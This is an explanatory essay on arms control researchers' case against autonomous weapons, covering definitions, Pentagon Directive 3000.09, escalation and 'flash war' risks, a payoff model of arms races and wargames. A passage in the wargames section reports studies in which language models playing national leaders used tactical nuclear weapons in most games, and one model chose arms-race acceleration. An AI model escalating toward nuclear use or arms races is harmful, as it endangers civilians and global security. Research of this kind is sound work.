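# Arms control researchers on autonomous weapons and the gradual loss of human control over killing

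## Autonomous weapons and the researchers who want to limit them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and engages (attacks) targets without further human intervention. This wording comes from a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, and people who want to ban such weapons also use it. The physicist Mark Gubrud, for example, adopted it almost unchanged in *Stopping killer robots* (2014). A remotely operated weapon, such as an armed drone controlled by a distant crew, also has nobody on board, but a person commands every attack.

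Since the late 1980s, a small group of arms control researchers has argued that machines should not decide whom or what to attack. Gubrud was among the first. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund, came to the same view, and in 2009 he and three colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a network of academics unaffiliated with the Red Cross. These researchers fear a series of small steps, each easy to defend, more than any single decision to hand killing over to machines.

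In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, a system that detects and tracks drones and other aerial threats and automatically aims firearms at them. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) treats it as a sign that autonomous weapons have reached the field. But detecting, tracking and aiming don't include firing, and whether such a gun counts as autonomous depends on whether a person or the system gives the final command to fire.

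### The steps of an attack

Researchers list the steps of an attack slightly differently. Gubrud's *How can we limit the threat posed by military robotics?* (2013) describes weapons that seek, locate, identify, verify and engage. *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016), by Frank Sauer, a researcher at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, describes weapons that seek, identify, track and attack. Four steps are enough to follow one attack: search, identification, selection and firing.

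A crew can launch a missile towards enemy warships that the missile's sensors cannot yet detect. The missile flies to the area and searches for them, using an antenna to collect radar signals and a lens to project infrared light onto a sensor. To identify a ship, as Gubrud (2015) described it, onboard computers process the signals, compare the pattern with a database and calculate a score, the "criteria match", for how well the unknown ship fits the description of an enemy cruiser. Weather, the angle of view and enemy countermeasures can degrade the signal. If the score passes a threshold that somebody set beforehand, the ship becomes a candidate, and if several ships pass, the program has to select one over the others. The last step is firing, which means the shot for a gun and the final approach for a missile already in flight.

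The threshold can be high, but Gubrud pointed out that it cannot require complete certainty, because then the missile would never hit anything. A higher threshold spares more cruise liners but also lets more cruisers get away. A person chooses this tradeoff before launch for all the ships the missile might meet, and software then applies it to the particular ship the missile encounters.

The legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) argues that armed forces understand target selection as a process in which operational, legal and other criteria narrow a pool of candidates in stages. On his account, even a genuinely autonomous weapon does not fully automate selection or identification. Gubrud would not dispute that people do a good deal beforehand, but he considers a weapon to be operating autonomously if nobody has to intervene after launch for the attack to go through. Sari describes well how military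 staffs work, but his account still leaves a program to make the last inference, that a particular echo is an enemy cruiser.

The division of labour between person and program varies with the way the weapon is operated.

| Step | Remotely operated | Software proposes, person approves | Supervised | Autonomous, unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Person, through the weapon's sensors | Software | Software | Software |
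| Identification | Person | Software | Software | Software |
| Selection | Person | Software suggests, person accepts or refuses | Software, unless a supervisor steps in | Software |
| Firing | Person gives the command | Person says "Go" | Software, unless a supervisor steps in | Software |

A person who operates a weapon remotely, or who must approve the attacks it proposes, is "in the loop" because no attack happens without their approval. A supervisor is "on the loop" if the weapon attacks unless they stop it. Conn (2016) notes in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* that the Pentagon counts supervised weapons as autonomous because they can select and engage targets without any action by the supervisor.

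Militaries already defend against incoming missiles and shells with weapons that can fire without anyone pressing a button, because there is no time for a human to decide. Sauer gives the Phalanx gun on naval ships and Israel's Iron Dome as examples. He calls them automatic rather than autonomous. Phalanx is fixed to a ship, fires at objects and repeats programmed actions within tight limits, whereas an autonomous weapon would roam an open, changing environment for a long time and attack various targets. He concedes that the contrast is artificial and that autonomy is a continuum.

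Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and another founder of ICRAC, doubts that a person's approval is always an adequate check on a weapon whose software proposes the targets. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, singled out ranked lists of targets. People tend to accept what a computer suggests, a habit psychologists call automation bias, and they will tend to take the top entry on a list unless they have the time and quiet to deliberate. In the web version of the paper, ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, he gives the example of a man firing a rifle. An operator may take him for a fighter when a quick look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf that is hunting his goats. Gubrud, who calls these weapons "nearly autonomous", worries that if they need only the word "Go" from a person, somebody can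 readily modify them to do without it.

### How the researchers came to the subject

Gubrud started from nanotechnology, the engineering of structures a few millionths of a millimetre across. Around 1988, the year a US Navy air defence system mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner, he was an intern at the Federation of American Scientists in Washington, where his task was to propose arms control for the new field. He decided to look for qualitatively new weapons that smaller and faster computers would make possible, rather than worry about tiny rifles. One of his first ideas was a ban on "autonomous kill decision by machines". He thought most people would agree to it, which made it a promising place to stop an arms race. When he raised the idea, people mostly stared, and military people angrily denied that anyone would consider letting a machine decide when to fire. This is his own recollection,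 from *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, an essay he wrote for IEEE Spectrum in 2016, nearly three decades later.

Gubrud worked on the subject from the margins of academia. While at the University of Maryland, he was already arguing in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, that artificial general intelligence had implications far beyond the Pentagon's picture of future war. He completed a doctorate in experimental physics there in 2010 and then joined Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, according to the biography attached to his talk *Stopping Killer Robots*. By 2016 he was teaching in a programme on peace, war and defence at the University of North Carolina. He set out his case in a series of papers between 2013 and 2016, and his judgments of particular weapons and of US policy date from those years.

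By the time of the interview *Uninhabited Systems and Arms Control* (2010), Altmann had spent 25 years on physics research for disarmament, including work on automatic sensors that states could use to check each other's compliance with agreements. From about 2000 he also assessed new military technologies, first microsystems and then nanotechnology, and repeatedly came across small military robots in both fields. In *Military Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, Altmann (2004) said that more than a quarter of the US nanotechnology programme's funding went to military work, and that the results might include autonomous systems of many sizes within 10 to 20 years.

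The physicists Altmann and Gubrud (2004) wrote in *Anticipating military nanotechnology* that "Autonomous 'killer robots' should be prohibited" and that a human should make any decision to attack a target.

ICRAC followed five years later. Altmann, Sharkey and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow had read one another's papers and were all worried that the plans of every US service had included robots that would choose their own targets since the early 2000s, while governments had not begun to discuss it. They met in Sheffield in September 2009, with one of them joining remotely (Altmann, Asaro and colleagues, 2013, *Armed military robots*). In ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009), the founders called for urgent talks on an arms control regime. They proposed that the talks consider a ban on armed autonomous systems, arguing that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision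 to kill people". They also wanted the talks to cover limits on remotely operated weapons and bans on nuclear-armed robots and on robot weapons in space.

A workshop in Berlin the next year produced a longer statement. Gubrud had suggested human control as its basic principle, one that needed no scientific or legal proof. The statement adopted this principle and called it unacceptable for machines to "control, determine, or decide upon the application of force". Twenty-one participants signed, including Gubrud, Altmann and Sauer, but others did not, and the statement records disagreement over ethics, policy and political strategy. Even the signatories allowed exceptions where automation had long been customary or where it protected people from immediate threats.

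Altmann said in 2010 that governments had hardly reacted at first. That changed after Human Rights Watch approached ICRAC in February 2012. The two formed a coalition with other organisations that October, and the coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at the British parliament in April 2013. Sauer, who has since served on an international panel on the regulation of autonomous weapons, became one of the group's steadier voices on what governments could realistically agree to. In *Stepping back from the brink*, he calls binding regulation difficult but imperative and feasible.

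### Two grounds for a limit

The coalition brought together two ways of thinking about weapons that are easily confused. One is international humanitarian law, the rules for conduct in war, which requires armed forces to distinguish fighters from civilians and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. Someone who works in this tradition asks whether the use of a weapon spares civilians, and who is responsible if it does not. In *Killer Robots*, published two years before ICRAC existed, Sparrow (2007) asked whom we should hold responsible when an autonomous weapon is involved in an atrocity.

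In arms control, the question is whether a weapon makes war more likely or worse. A weapon can comply with humanitarian law and still do either, for instance by giving one side a reason to strike first. This is why the founders of ICRAC wanted limits on the range and armament of weapons that stay under full human command, and on their deployment in postures that threaten other states. Gubrud argued that supporters of a ban therefore need to show only that autonomous weapons threaten human and global security and that arms control can deal with the threat. They don't have to prove that the weapons already violate the law, and in his view proving it would make a new treaty seem unnecessary.

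Most of the researchers use both arguments, and Altmann is unusually candid about how the humanitarian one could fail. In the 2010 interview he called civilian deaths the most pressing issue. He expected that for one or two decades no machine would judge a complex situation in war as well as a capable human commander, so existing law, properly applied, would already rule out autonomous attack. But he added that if robots one day consistently did better than people, one could argue that humanitarian law even demanded replacing the people. The longer of his two estimates ends in 2030, and he made it with a field in mind that had progressed slowly for fifty years.

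Unlike the argument about civilian harm, the security argument does not weaken as the machines improve. If anything it grows stronger, because rivals would feel compelled to match a very capable weapon. Gubrud wrote in 2014 that autonomous weapons could be militarily potent "and therefore pose a great threat". An opponent who shows that a weapon distinguishes civilians from combatants better than a frightened nineteen-year-old has therefore not answered the security argument. But if a weapon really would save civilians, banning it for the sake of stability would mean that some of them die, which arms controllers sometimes overlook. Supporters of a ban need to explain why the wars it prevents would kill more people. Gubrud partly addresses this in a 2016 essay. He grants that an intelligent weapon could sometimes do less harm than a cruder one, but replies that human-controlled robots could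 often do as well and that the comparison leaves out the arms race.

### Limits before deployment

Preventive arms control means agreeing on limits before a weapon is widely deployed. Its appeal is that governments give up planned weapons more easily than weapons they already have. Altmann's 2009 research project on armed uncrewed vehicles illustrates the method. The researchers first compile what exists in laboratories and in service. They then describe the technical properties to expect over the next twenty years, with approximate dates, and assess the dangers these future systems could pose to peace and security. Finally, they look for possible limits and ways to verify them.

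Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty through which states prohibit or restrict weapons they consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Each type of weapon has a separate protocol, and decisions require consensus, so a single state can block them. One protocol offers a precedent for autonomous weapons because it banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had made them a normal weapon. Sauer would like to see the same done for autonomous weapons but warns that the comparison has limits, because autonomy matters more to armed forces than blinding lasers did and because universities and companies are developing the same technology for civilian use.

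According to Gubrud, people who propose preventive arms control hear three objections, usually in the same order. The first is that autonomous weapons are "indefinable", because nobody can say where an ordinary homing missile ends and an autonomous weapon begins, so a treaty could not specify what it bans. The second is that a ban would be "unverifiable". Sauer, who favours a ban, asks how an inspector could tell that a given weapon is not operating autonomously at a given moment if full autonomy comes down to flipping a switch in software. The third, in Gubrud's paraphrase, is that "it's too late; everybody's already got the weapons".

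The last objection is hard to reconcile with the first, since anyone who says that everybody has the weapons must have some idea of what they are. Yet it has gained the most force over time. In 2016 Sauer could write that only precursors and demonstrators existed. In September 2026 the magazine Jacobin published an interview with Sparrow under the headline *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), which an opponent of a ban could quote as readily as a supporter. Gubrud had responded to the objection in 2015 by asking: if killer robots are already appearing, should that not spur efforts to stop them?

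## Why they fear an arms race and accidental war

The security argument begins with two rival powers, one of which is about to field weapons that choose their own targets. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) use Cold War terms to describe what they expect to happen next. In 1985 the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, called a deployment destabilising if the other side was likely to respond with its own, provoking a still larger one. It also called weapons destabilising if, in a crisis, they gave a government a reason to attack before it had time to collect reliable information. Crisis stability is the opposite condition, in which neither side gains by striking first during a confrontation.

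An arms race can produce weapons that make a crisis dangerous. The nuclear arms race produced missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. These missiles made both sides more afraid of a first strike, and so more inclined to launch on warning alone.

### From one deployment to an exchange of fire

In March 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defense secretary, explained how a government that would rather not deploy autonomous weapons might end up doing so. Sauer quotes him as saying that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine, except where events move faster than humans can react, as in cyber warfare. But Work said it might face a competitor who was more willing to delegate, and would then have to decide how to compete. Gubrud's IEEE Spectrum essay describes the same reaction in Russia, which in 2013 moved to set up its own version of DARPA,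 the Pentagon's research agency. A deputy prime minister, Dmitry Rogozin, pointed to American developments and called for weapons that "strike on their own". Calling for such weapons is not the same as deploying them, but officials in both countries were already treating the other side's plans as a reason for their own.

Matching a rival's autonomous weapons would also be cheap. A state that wants nuclear weapons needs ores and centrifuges, whereas Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to draw on civilian drones and sensors, and on software that anyone can copy and hackers can steal. They note that the price of lidar, a laser sensor used in self-driving cars, had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. Because a lead would be so easy to lose, they expect governments to hurry rather than give up the race, and to move faster than diplomats can negotiate limits. Governments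 that fear coming second are also likely to cut testing short, because it takes time.

Altmann and Sauer imagine a severe political crisis in which both sides have deployed swarms, large groups of small drones that coordinate among themselves, close to each other. The control software has to react to signs of attack within a split second, because a swarm that waits may not survive. If one side's sensors register a glint of sunlight as the flame of a rocket, its drones take evasive action or fire. The other side's software then detects a sudden movement or a real shot and responds in turn. Neither commander has ordered any of this, and neither could have rehearsed the encounter, because each side keeps its software secret from the other.

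Competing computer programs have already set off runaway reactions in civilian life. In 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. Nobody had bought it by the time one of the sellers stepped in. The "flash crash" of May 2010 did more damage. High-speed trading programs helped to bring down US share prices before automatic "circuit breakers" suspended trading. Altmann and Sauer point out that a stock exchange has an authority that can enforce such a pause on everyone, but international politics does not. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, makes the same comparison in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. He worries about a "flash war" and sees no good way to call a timeout in one.

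During the Cold War, human judgment and the distance missiles had to travel allowed a pause before any response. In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that five US missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, distrusted the system and thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He called the radar stations, which had detected nothing, and reported a malfunction, although he later put the odds that the attack was real at about even. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov had minutes to check because missiles take 10 to 30 minutes to arrive. Swarms facing each other at close range would leave no time for a person to do the same.

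This is the most persuasive part of the argument, but it applies to less of a war than the phrase "flash war" suggests. Scharre observes that software does not make missiles and aircraft fly much faster, and he estimates that a missile exchange would still take hours and a ground invasion at least days. Political leaders would therefore have some time between the first clash and a large war. But by then people may have died, the public may be demanding revenge, and each government may be unsure whether the other meant to attack.

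Altmann and Sauer also fear deliberate attacks. Swarms would be cheap, would put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk, and could overwhelm a defence from many directions, all of which would favour whoever attacks first. They could also damage the antennas and sensors that nuclear forces depend on. Kimball (2026) warned in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that autonomous weapons loitering near nuclear forces could make states doubt their ability to retaliate and tempt them to strike first. Scharre considers a successful disarming strike extremely unlikely, because the attacker would have to find nearly every mobile missile and submarine. But he agrees that a government that only feels exposed may build more warheads or launch sooner, and he thinks this explains part of China's nuclear build-up.

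### The arms race as a game

An example from game theory shows why two governments might deploy weapons that both would prefer to do without. The numbers are illustrative, and each cell gives the first state's payoff, then its rival's.

| | Rival holds back | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **First state holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First state deploys** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, the first state gets a payoff of 4 by deploying and 3 by holding back. If the rival deploys, the first state gets 1 by deploying and 0 by holding back. Deploying is therefore better in either case. The same is true for the rival, so both deploy and each gets 1, when each would have gotten 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

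Now suppose that the two states agree to hold back and that each has a probability p of catching the other if it cheats. A state that catches the other cheating deploys too, which leaves the cheater with 1. Cheating is then worth 4 with probability 1 − p and 1 with probability p, for an average of 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. Holding back is worth 3, so it is the better choice when p is above one third.

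A treaty could therefore deter cheating even if inspectors missed most of it. Detecting any cheating is a separate problem, since a banned weapon may differ from a permitted one only in its software. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models two countries that agree to restrain their AI development, puts the detection probability needed for deterrence at about 32 percent. This is close to the one third in the simple example only because of the numbers chosen. At that threshold, a country that cheats still has about a 68 percent chance of getting away with it. A government worried about being the victim will want a much higher probability of detection than the one that makes cheating unprofitable on average.

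The threshold also depends on payoffs that nobody can measure. If deploying alone were worth 10, p would have to exceed about 78 percent. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state one time in ten, and the agreement then collapses into mutual deployment, the threshold rises from 33 to 40 percent. The example also assumes an immediate response to cheating. In practice, the victim would need time to build its own weapons, and the cheat would have an advantage until then. Finally, the example has only two players, but software that is easy to copy would bring in many more.

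The largest omission is accidental war. If mutual deployment is likely to cause such a war, its payoff should be lower than 1, which makes cheating less attractive. At a payoff of 0, the threshold falls to one quarter. Below 0, the victim would do better to stay unarmed than to respond in kind, so the threat meant to deter cheating is no longer credible.

Deploying alone might also be dangerous for the state that does it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues something similar about a race to build superintelligent AI, which it calls a trust dilemma, meaning that each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to. In the example, if deploying alone were worth 2.5 instead of 4, holding back would be the best reply to a rival who held back, even without inspectors. Autonomous weapons probably do not fit this description. Altmann and Sauer say that their mechanism of escalation would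 not operate against an opponent who lacks such weapons, so a state that deployed alone would not face the danger that is supposed to restrain it.

### Rules of the road

Scharre shares much of this fear but has proposed a different remedy. According to Gubrud, Scharre suggested that states negotiate "rules of the road" for autonomous systems and keep people in their battle networks as "fail-safes". Gubrud replied that this would be a hard job for people, who would have to stay calm while machines signaled an attack. He warned that the weapons might already be fighting by the time people had sorted out a false alarm. He added that if governments cannot agree on something as simple as a verified ban, they are less likely to agree on a complicated system of rules.

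The first reply is stronger than the second. Petrov did remain calm, but he had minutes, and a person with less than a second is a poor fail-safe. As for the second, states sometimes accept rules because they get to keep the weapons. The United States and Russia have an Incidents at Sea agreement that restricts how their forces may behave near each other without requiring either to give up ships. But such rules were written for crewed ships and aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel, flew in front of a US drone over the Black Sea and then struck it. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), the Russian pilot's manoeuvres would have broken the agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew.

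The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), the Washington think tank where Scharre works, has tried to fill this gap by proposing measures to prevent dangerous incidents between US and Chinese uncrewed systems. According to Breaking Defense (2024), experts who played through the problem in a tabletop game concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China refused them or agreed and then cheated. This partly answers Gubrud, since a country can restrain itself without anyone's consent, but its rules would govern only its own swarm. Scharre finds the idea of a speed limit on warfare appealing but admits he does not know how to put it into practice.

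Altmann and Sauer considered a tougher version, in which the leading powers would limit or rule out encounters between autonomous weapons and put nuclear forces off limits as targets. They thought it unlikely that any capable state would give up that much military capability. But this objection applies even more strongly to the ban they recommend, which would require the same states to give up more. They defend the ban on the grounds that it would also address the legal and ethical concerns, though these probably matter least to the governments with the most capability to lose.

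### Could uncrewed forces calm a crisis?

There is some evidence that losing a drone leads to less escalation than losing a crewed aircraft. War on the Rocks published the results of an experiment in which groups of players faced the same crisis over a downed aircraft. Groups told that it was a drone escalated less than groups told that it had a crew, which makes sense because there were no deaths to avenge. But the players were people with time to discuss their response, so the experiment did not test how machines would react to each other. It also began after the aircraft had been shot down. Altmann and Sauer argue that governments take more risks with uncrewed forces, so removing the crew may make losses more frequent even if it makes each one easier to forgive.

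Scharre suggests that automated defence might also deter attackers by making the defender's response more reliable, and that better surveillance makes it harder to prepare a surprise attack. On the Ukrainian front, drones overhead make it difficult for either army to gather troops for an assault unseen. But he also thinks automation could make war more likely. Governments can count tanks, but they cannot easily compare two secret swarming algorithms without fighting, so each may believe that it would win. He does not claim to know which effect is larger. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that stability between nuclear powers will depend fundamentally on whether each could still retaliate after a first strike. If that is right, small swarms matter most where they threaten nuclear forces.

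### Wargames and simulations

Direct evidence for machine-speed escalation is scarce. Scharre says there has been no real example of an accidental war. Automated defences have made mistakes, as when US Patriot missile batteries hit friendly forces in 2003, but the victims' weapons did not automatically fire back. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* said that researchers had yet to explore claims about AI's destabilising effects beyond the literature. The Forge's review, *Autonomous and Automated Weapon Systems and Traditional Dynamics Conflict Escalation*, likewise criticised a report for offering few actual cases of the escalation it expected from automated systems.

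*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes the most relevant wargame. It reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve, which is worrying if higher levels make accidents more likely. The researchers called the work exploratory, and people had to decide what the imagined machines would do.

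A more recent game shows how uncertainty about who attacked can feed a crisis. Garlauskas (2026), in *Aquatic Tiger*, described a two-day exercise that the Atlantic Council held in November 2025. One team played the United States, another played China, and a third ran the game and decided the results over three turns. The US team had long-range, AI-controlled underwater drones that could communicate little while submerged. In the second turn, a Chinese frigate sank a Taiwanese coast guard vessel. Shortly afterwards the frigate exploded, apparently hit by a torpedo or an underwater drone. The China team assumed that the Americans were involved, declared a full blockade and went on to strike bases on Taiwan. The conflict was still escalating when the game ended. The game supports the worry about misread incidents, but its designers wanted to learn whether the drones would be militarily useful,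 and people made every decision to escalate, so it has little bearing on the worry about speed.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading language models play opposing leaders in nuclear crises, in 21 match-ups. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. Panda and Reddie's critical response, *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), notes that such experiments produce alarming headlines.

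The results also vary with the set-up. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises an earlier study in which all five models tested tended to escalate, though peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones. But in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), AI players given a border dispute between two nuclear powers avoided war over several turns. This surprised the researchers, who then raised the stakes by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Models differ even when asked directly about autonomous weapons. In one test scenario from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a model advises a defence minister whose choice has the same structure as the payoff table above. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept limits.

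These experiments put a machine in the place of a president, which hardly anyone proposes, and provide little evidence about software that steers a swarm. A more relevant test would run two control programs, written in secret by separate teams, against each other in a simulator and feed one a false alarm. Even that test would lack the real opponent's program. Altmann and Sauer find this alarming because nobody can establish in advance that such an encounter is safe, but the same gap prevents anyone from establishing how dangerous it would be.

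## The difficulty of defining an autonomous weapon

To keep two swarms from triggering each other, governments would have to agree on which weapons to restrict. The usual first objection to a ban is that nobody can define these weapons. Most attempts to define them start from the Pentagon's definitions, which seem clear except about what selecting a target involves.

### The Pentagon's definitions

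The usual definition of an autonomous weapon comes from Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The 2012 version referred to intervention by a "human operator" and the 2023 version refers only to an "operator". The change makes no difference because, as Sari notes, the 2023 version defines an operator as a person. The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

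The word "intended" makes the classification depend on purpose, so two identical missiles could be classified differently because their owners plan to use them differently. The word "selected" is a bigger problem. Gubrud showed in 2015 that a semi-autonomous weapon may do everything an autonomous one does except select targets: it may seek, detect, identify and prioritise possible targets, then attack the selected ones. The operator may even make the selection before the weapon starts looking. The 2012 directive explained target selection only as the decision that a particular target or group of targets should be attacked. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) asked whether, in practice, the operator has to move a cursor over the target's image, whether saying "Go" is enough when there is only one possible group of targets, and whether a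 conscious thought would be enough with a brain-computer interface.

Suppose a naval officer can order a missile to strike a set of coordinates, to find and hit the particular cruiser that left port this morning, or to sink any enemy cruiser in a certain strait. The officer has clearly chosen what to hit in the first case, but only a category of target in the third. The second case is harder to classify because the officer has one ship in mind, but the missile has to identify it among the ships it meets. The directive's definitions do not settle whether the officer's decision is precise enough to count as selection.

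Under the Pentagon's 2012 directive, the approval a new weapon needed depended on whether it was classed as autonomous. Three senior officials had to certify a lethal autonomous weapon before the Pentagon funded its development and again before the armed forces received it, though urgent military need could justify a waiver. Semi-autonomous weapons did not need this certification. Some journalists interpreted the requirement as a moratorium on killer robots, but the Pentagon denied that it was one.

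The revised directive was still Pentagon policy in 2026. That March, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* presented Schneider's interview with Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist who had overseen the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive. Horowitz said the directive governs how the Pentagon develops and fields autonomous weapons, and that separate guidance, tied to humanitarian law, keeps people involved in decisions to use force.

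### A missile that looks for its own ship

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) convinced Gubrud that the US categories did not work. In a promotional video by its maker, Lockheed Martin, the missile steers around unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet, identifies the one ship it will attack among others nearby, and plans its final approach to get past the ship's defences. It does all this out of contact with any person, though possibly in contact with other missiles. When Gubrud described it in 2015, it was entering production and the US military planned to deploy it in 2018.

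In December 2013, Gubrud went to a robotics contest that DARPA ran near Miami and asked officials there whether the missile was an autonomous weapon, which would mean it needed the senior officials' certification. The officials at the contest did not answer. John Markoff, a New York Times reporter, later got confirmation that the Pentagon classed the missile as semi-autonomous. Gubrud could not find out what more it would have to do to count as autonomous.

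A respectable argument supports the Pentagon's classification. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, compares such cases with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that pilots fire at aircraft too far away to see. The pilot decides to launch based on long-range radar data, and the missile then uses its own radar to find and destroy the target. Several air forces use it, and Horowitz notes that nobody regards it as an autonomous weapon. Sari gives a reason for treating some homing weapons this way. If people have already identified and approved one target at a known location, a sensor that helps the missile hit it more accurately isn't choosing between alternatives.

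But Sari adds that a homing missile becomes a different case once its settings allow it to attack any member of a category within a search area. The hardware can be the same. A missile that looks for a fleet and then picks one ship from it falls between these two cases, and the label "semi-autonomous" hides how much of the choosing the missile does.

### The argument with Scharre and Horowitz

Gubrud discussed this with Horowitz and with Scharre, a principal author of the 2012 directive. By Gubrud's account, they suggested a clearer wording, in which a semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets "that a human has decided are to be engaged". They preferred to use the word "decision" only for people, because applying it to a weapon would raise "murky issues of machine intelligence and free will".

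Gubrud thought that this clarified very little. If a weapon counts as semi-autonomous whenever a person nominates its target, he wrote, even the Terminator of the films might qualify, provided that its orders came from a person and not a computer. He also thought the idea that machines make decisions was clear. To an engineer, a program makes a decision when it sorts sensor readings and then triggers one action or another, whether or not it has a mind.

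Scharre and Horowitz had a better argument based on the Wren, a German torpedo of the Second World War that steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. If a weapon like that is autonomous, they wrote, autonomous weapons are so old that "this entire discussion is a lot of fuss for nothing". Horowitz wrote more cautiously in his 2016 essay that if homing munitions "select and engage" targets, autonomous weapons have existed since the 1940s. He also observed that almost everyone in the debate, including the campaigners, agreed that the weapons they were worried about differed fundamentally from those in use. He concluded that the category should include only weapons that work appreciably differently from existing ones.

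A broad definition isn't wrong just because it includes old weapons such as the torpedo. Horowitz's own test is weak because "the weapons of today" change. A missile that would have looked appreciably different in 1990 was ordinary by 2016, so a definition that always starts from the current arsenal might never cover anything. Gubrud answered that the fuss was about the future, and that the new anti-ship missile offered a glimpse of it. He agreed with his colleague Heather Roff, who had called autonomous versus semi-autonomous "a distinction without a difference".

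Horowitz's examples in the 2026 interview with Schneider make the distinction look even odder. He counts the Phalanx naval gun as autonomous because an operator can switch on a program that finds and shoots at incoming missiles. He counts a missile that homes in on enemy radar as semi-autonomous because a pilot fired it believing that a legitimate radar was there. Yet the sailor can switch the gun off again, while nobody controls the missile after launch, even if, as Horowitz himself says, the radar turns out to be on the roof of a school. The US label therefore depends on what somebody had in mind at launch and is a poor guide to how much control anyone has afterwards.

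Gubrud's alternative, which he calls "autonomy without mystery", ignores what people intended. Under this definition, a weapon is autonomous if it operates without further human intervention, even if it hits what its users wanted it to hit, since that only means it "hasn't malfunctioned (yet)". Gubrud openly says that the torpedo, the AMRAAM and the radar-homing missile were therefore already autonomous.

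### Every match is a probability

Gubrud's approach makes most sense when the missile has to recognise its target. The threshold for a match must be set below certainty, so the missile will sometimes misidentify targets.

Suppose a strait contains 20 ships, one of which is an enemy cruiser. The missile's software has a 95% chance of recognising the cruiser if it scans it, and a 2% chance of mistaking each of the other 19 ships for it. If the missile scanned every ship, it would produce on average 0.95 correct matches and 19 × 0.02 = 0.38 false ones. About 71% of the matches would therefore be correct (0.95 out of 1.33). The other 29% would be false, despite the low error rate for each harmless ship, because there are 19 harmless ships and only one cruiser.

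A missile can attack only once. If it meets the ships in random order and attacks the first that matches, and if its errors are independent, it hits the cruiser about 79% of the time, some other ship about 18% of the time, and nothing the remaining 3%. A stricter threshold would make the missile less likely to mistake another ship for the cruiser, but also less likely to recognise the cruiser itself. If the chance of recognising the cruiser fell to 80% and the chance of mistaking each other ship for it fell to 0.5%, about 89% of matches would be right.

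The result depends just as much on where the missile is searching. With one cruiser among 200 ships, the original software would produce almost four false matches on average, and only about 19% of its matches would be right. With only one other ship nearby, about 98% would be right. If the cruiser had left before the missile arrived, any match would be wrong.

This gives Scharre and Horowitz some support. The human decision matters, because an officer who chooses an empty stretch of sea and a good moment does more for accuracy than an engineer who halves the error rate. A person at a periscope also makes mistakes. Gubrud acknowledges this when he compares every shooter, human or robot, to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows and mistake them for real things. But the officer's choice determines only the odds of hitting the right ship. The officer selected "the enemy cruiser",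 and software then identified a particular hull as that cruiser, wrongly in 18 attacks out of 100. The weapon's classification as semi-autonomous is unlikely to matter to people on a cruise liner hit by mistake.

### From higher-level intent to any weapon that selects

Governments can avoid these awkward cases by defining autonomy so demandingly that no existing weapon qualifies, as Britain has done. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, his written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, Enemark quotes a British definition under which an autonomous system must be able to understand "higher-level intent and direction" and to decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight. He thinks it would cover only weapons run by highly sophisticated future AI. Under this definition, the Ministry of Defence could give its assurance that it neither operated lethal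 autonomous weapons nor planned to develop any, and a ban would not require any government to give up a weapon it has now.

Enemark points out that people sometimes defend a weapon by saying it is not "fully autonomous", although automating even some of its functions might leave too little human control. When the AI company Anthropic objected to the use of its models in "fully autonomous weapons", Horowitz told Schneider that nobody knew what the phrase meant.

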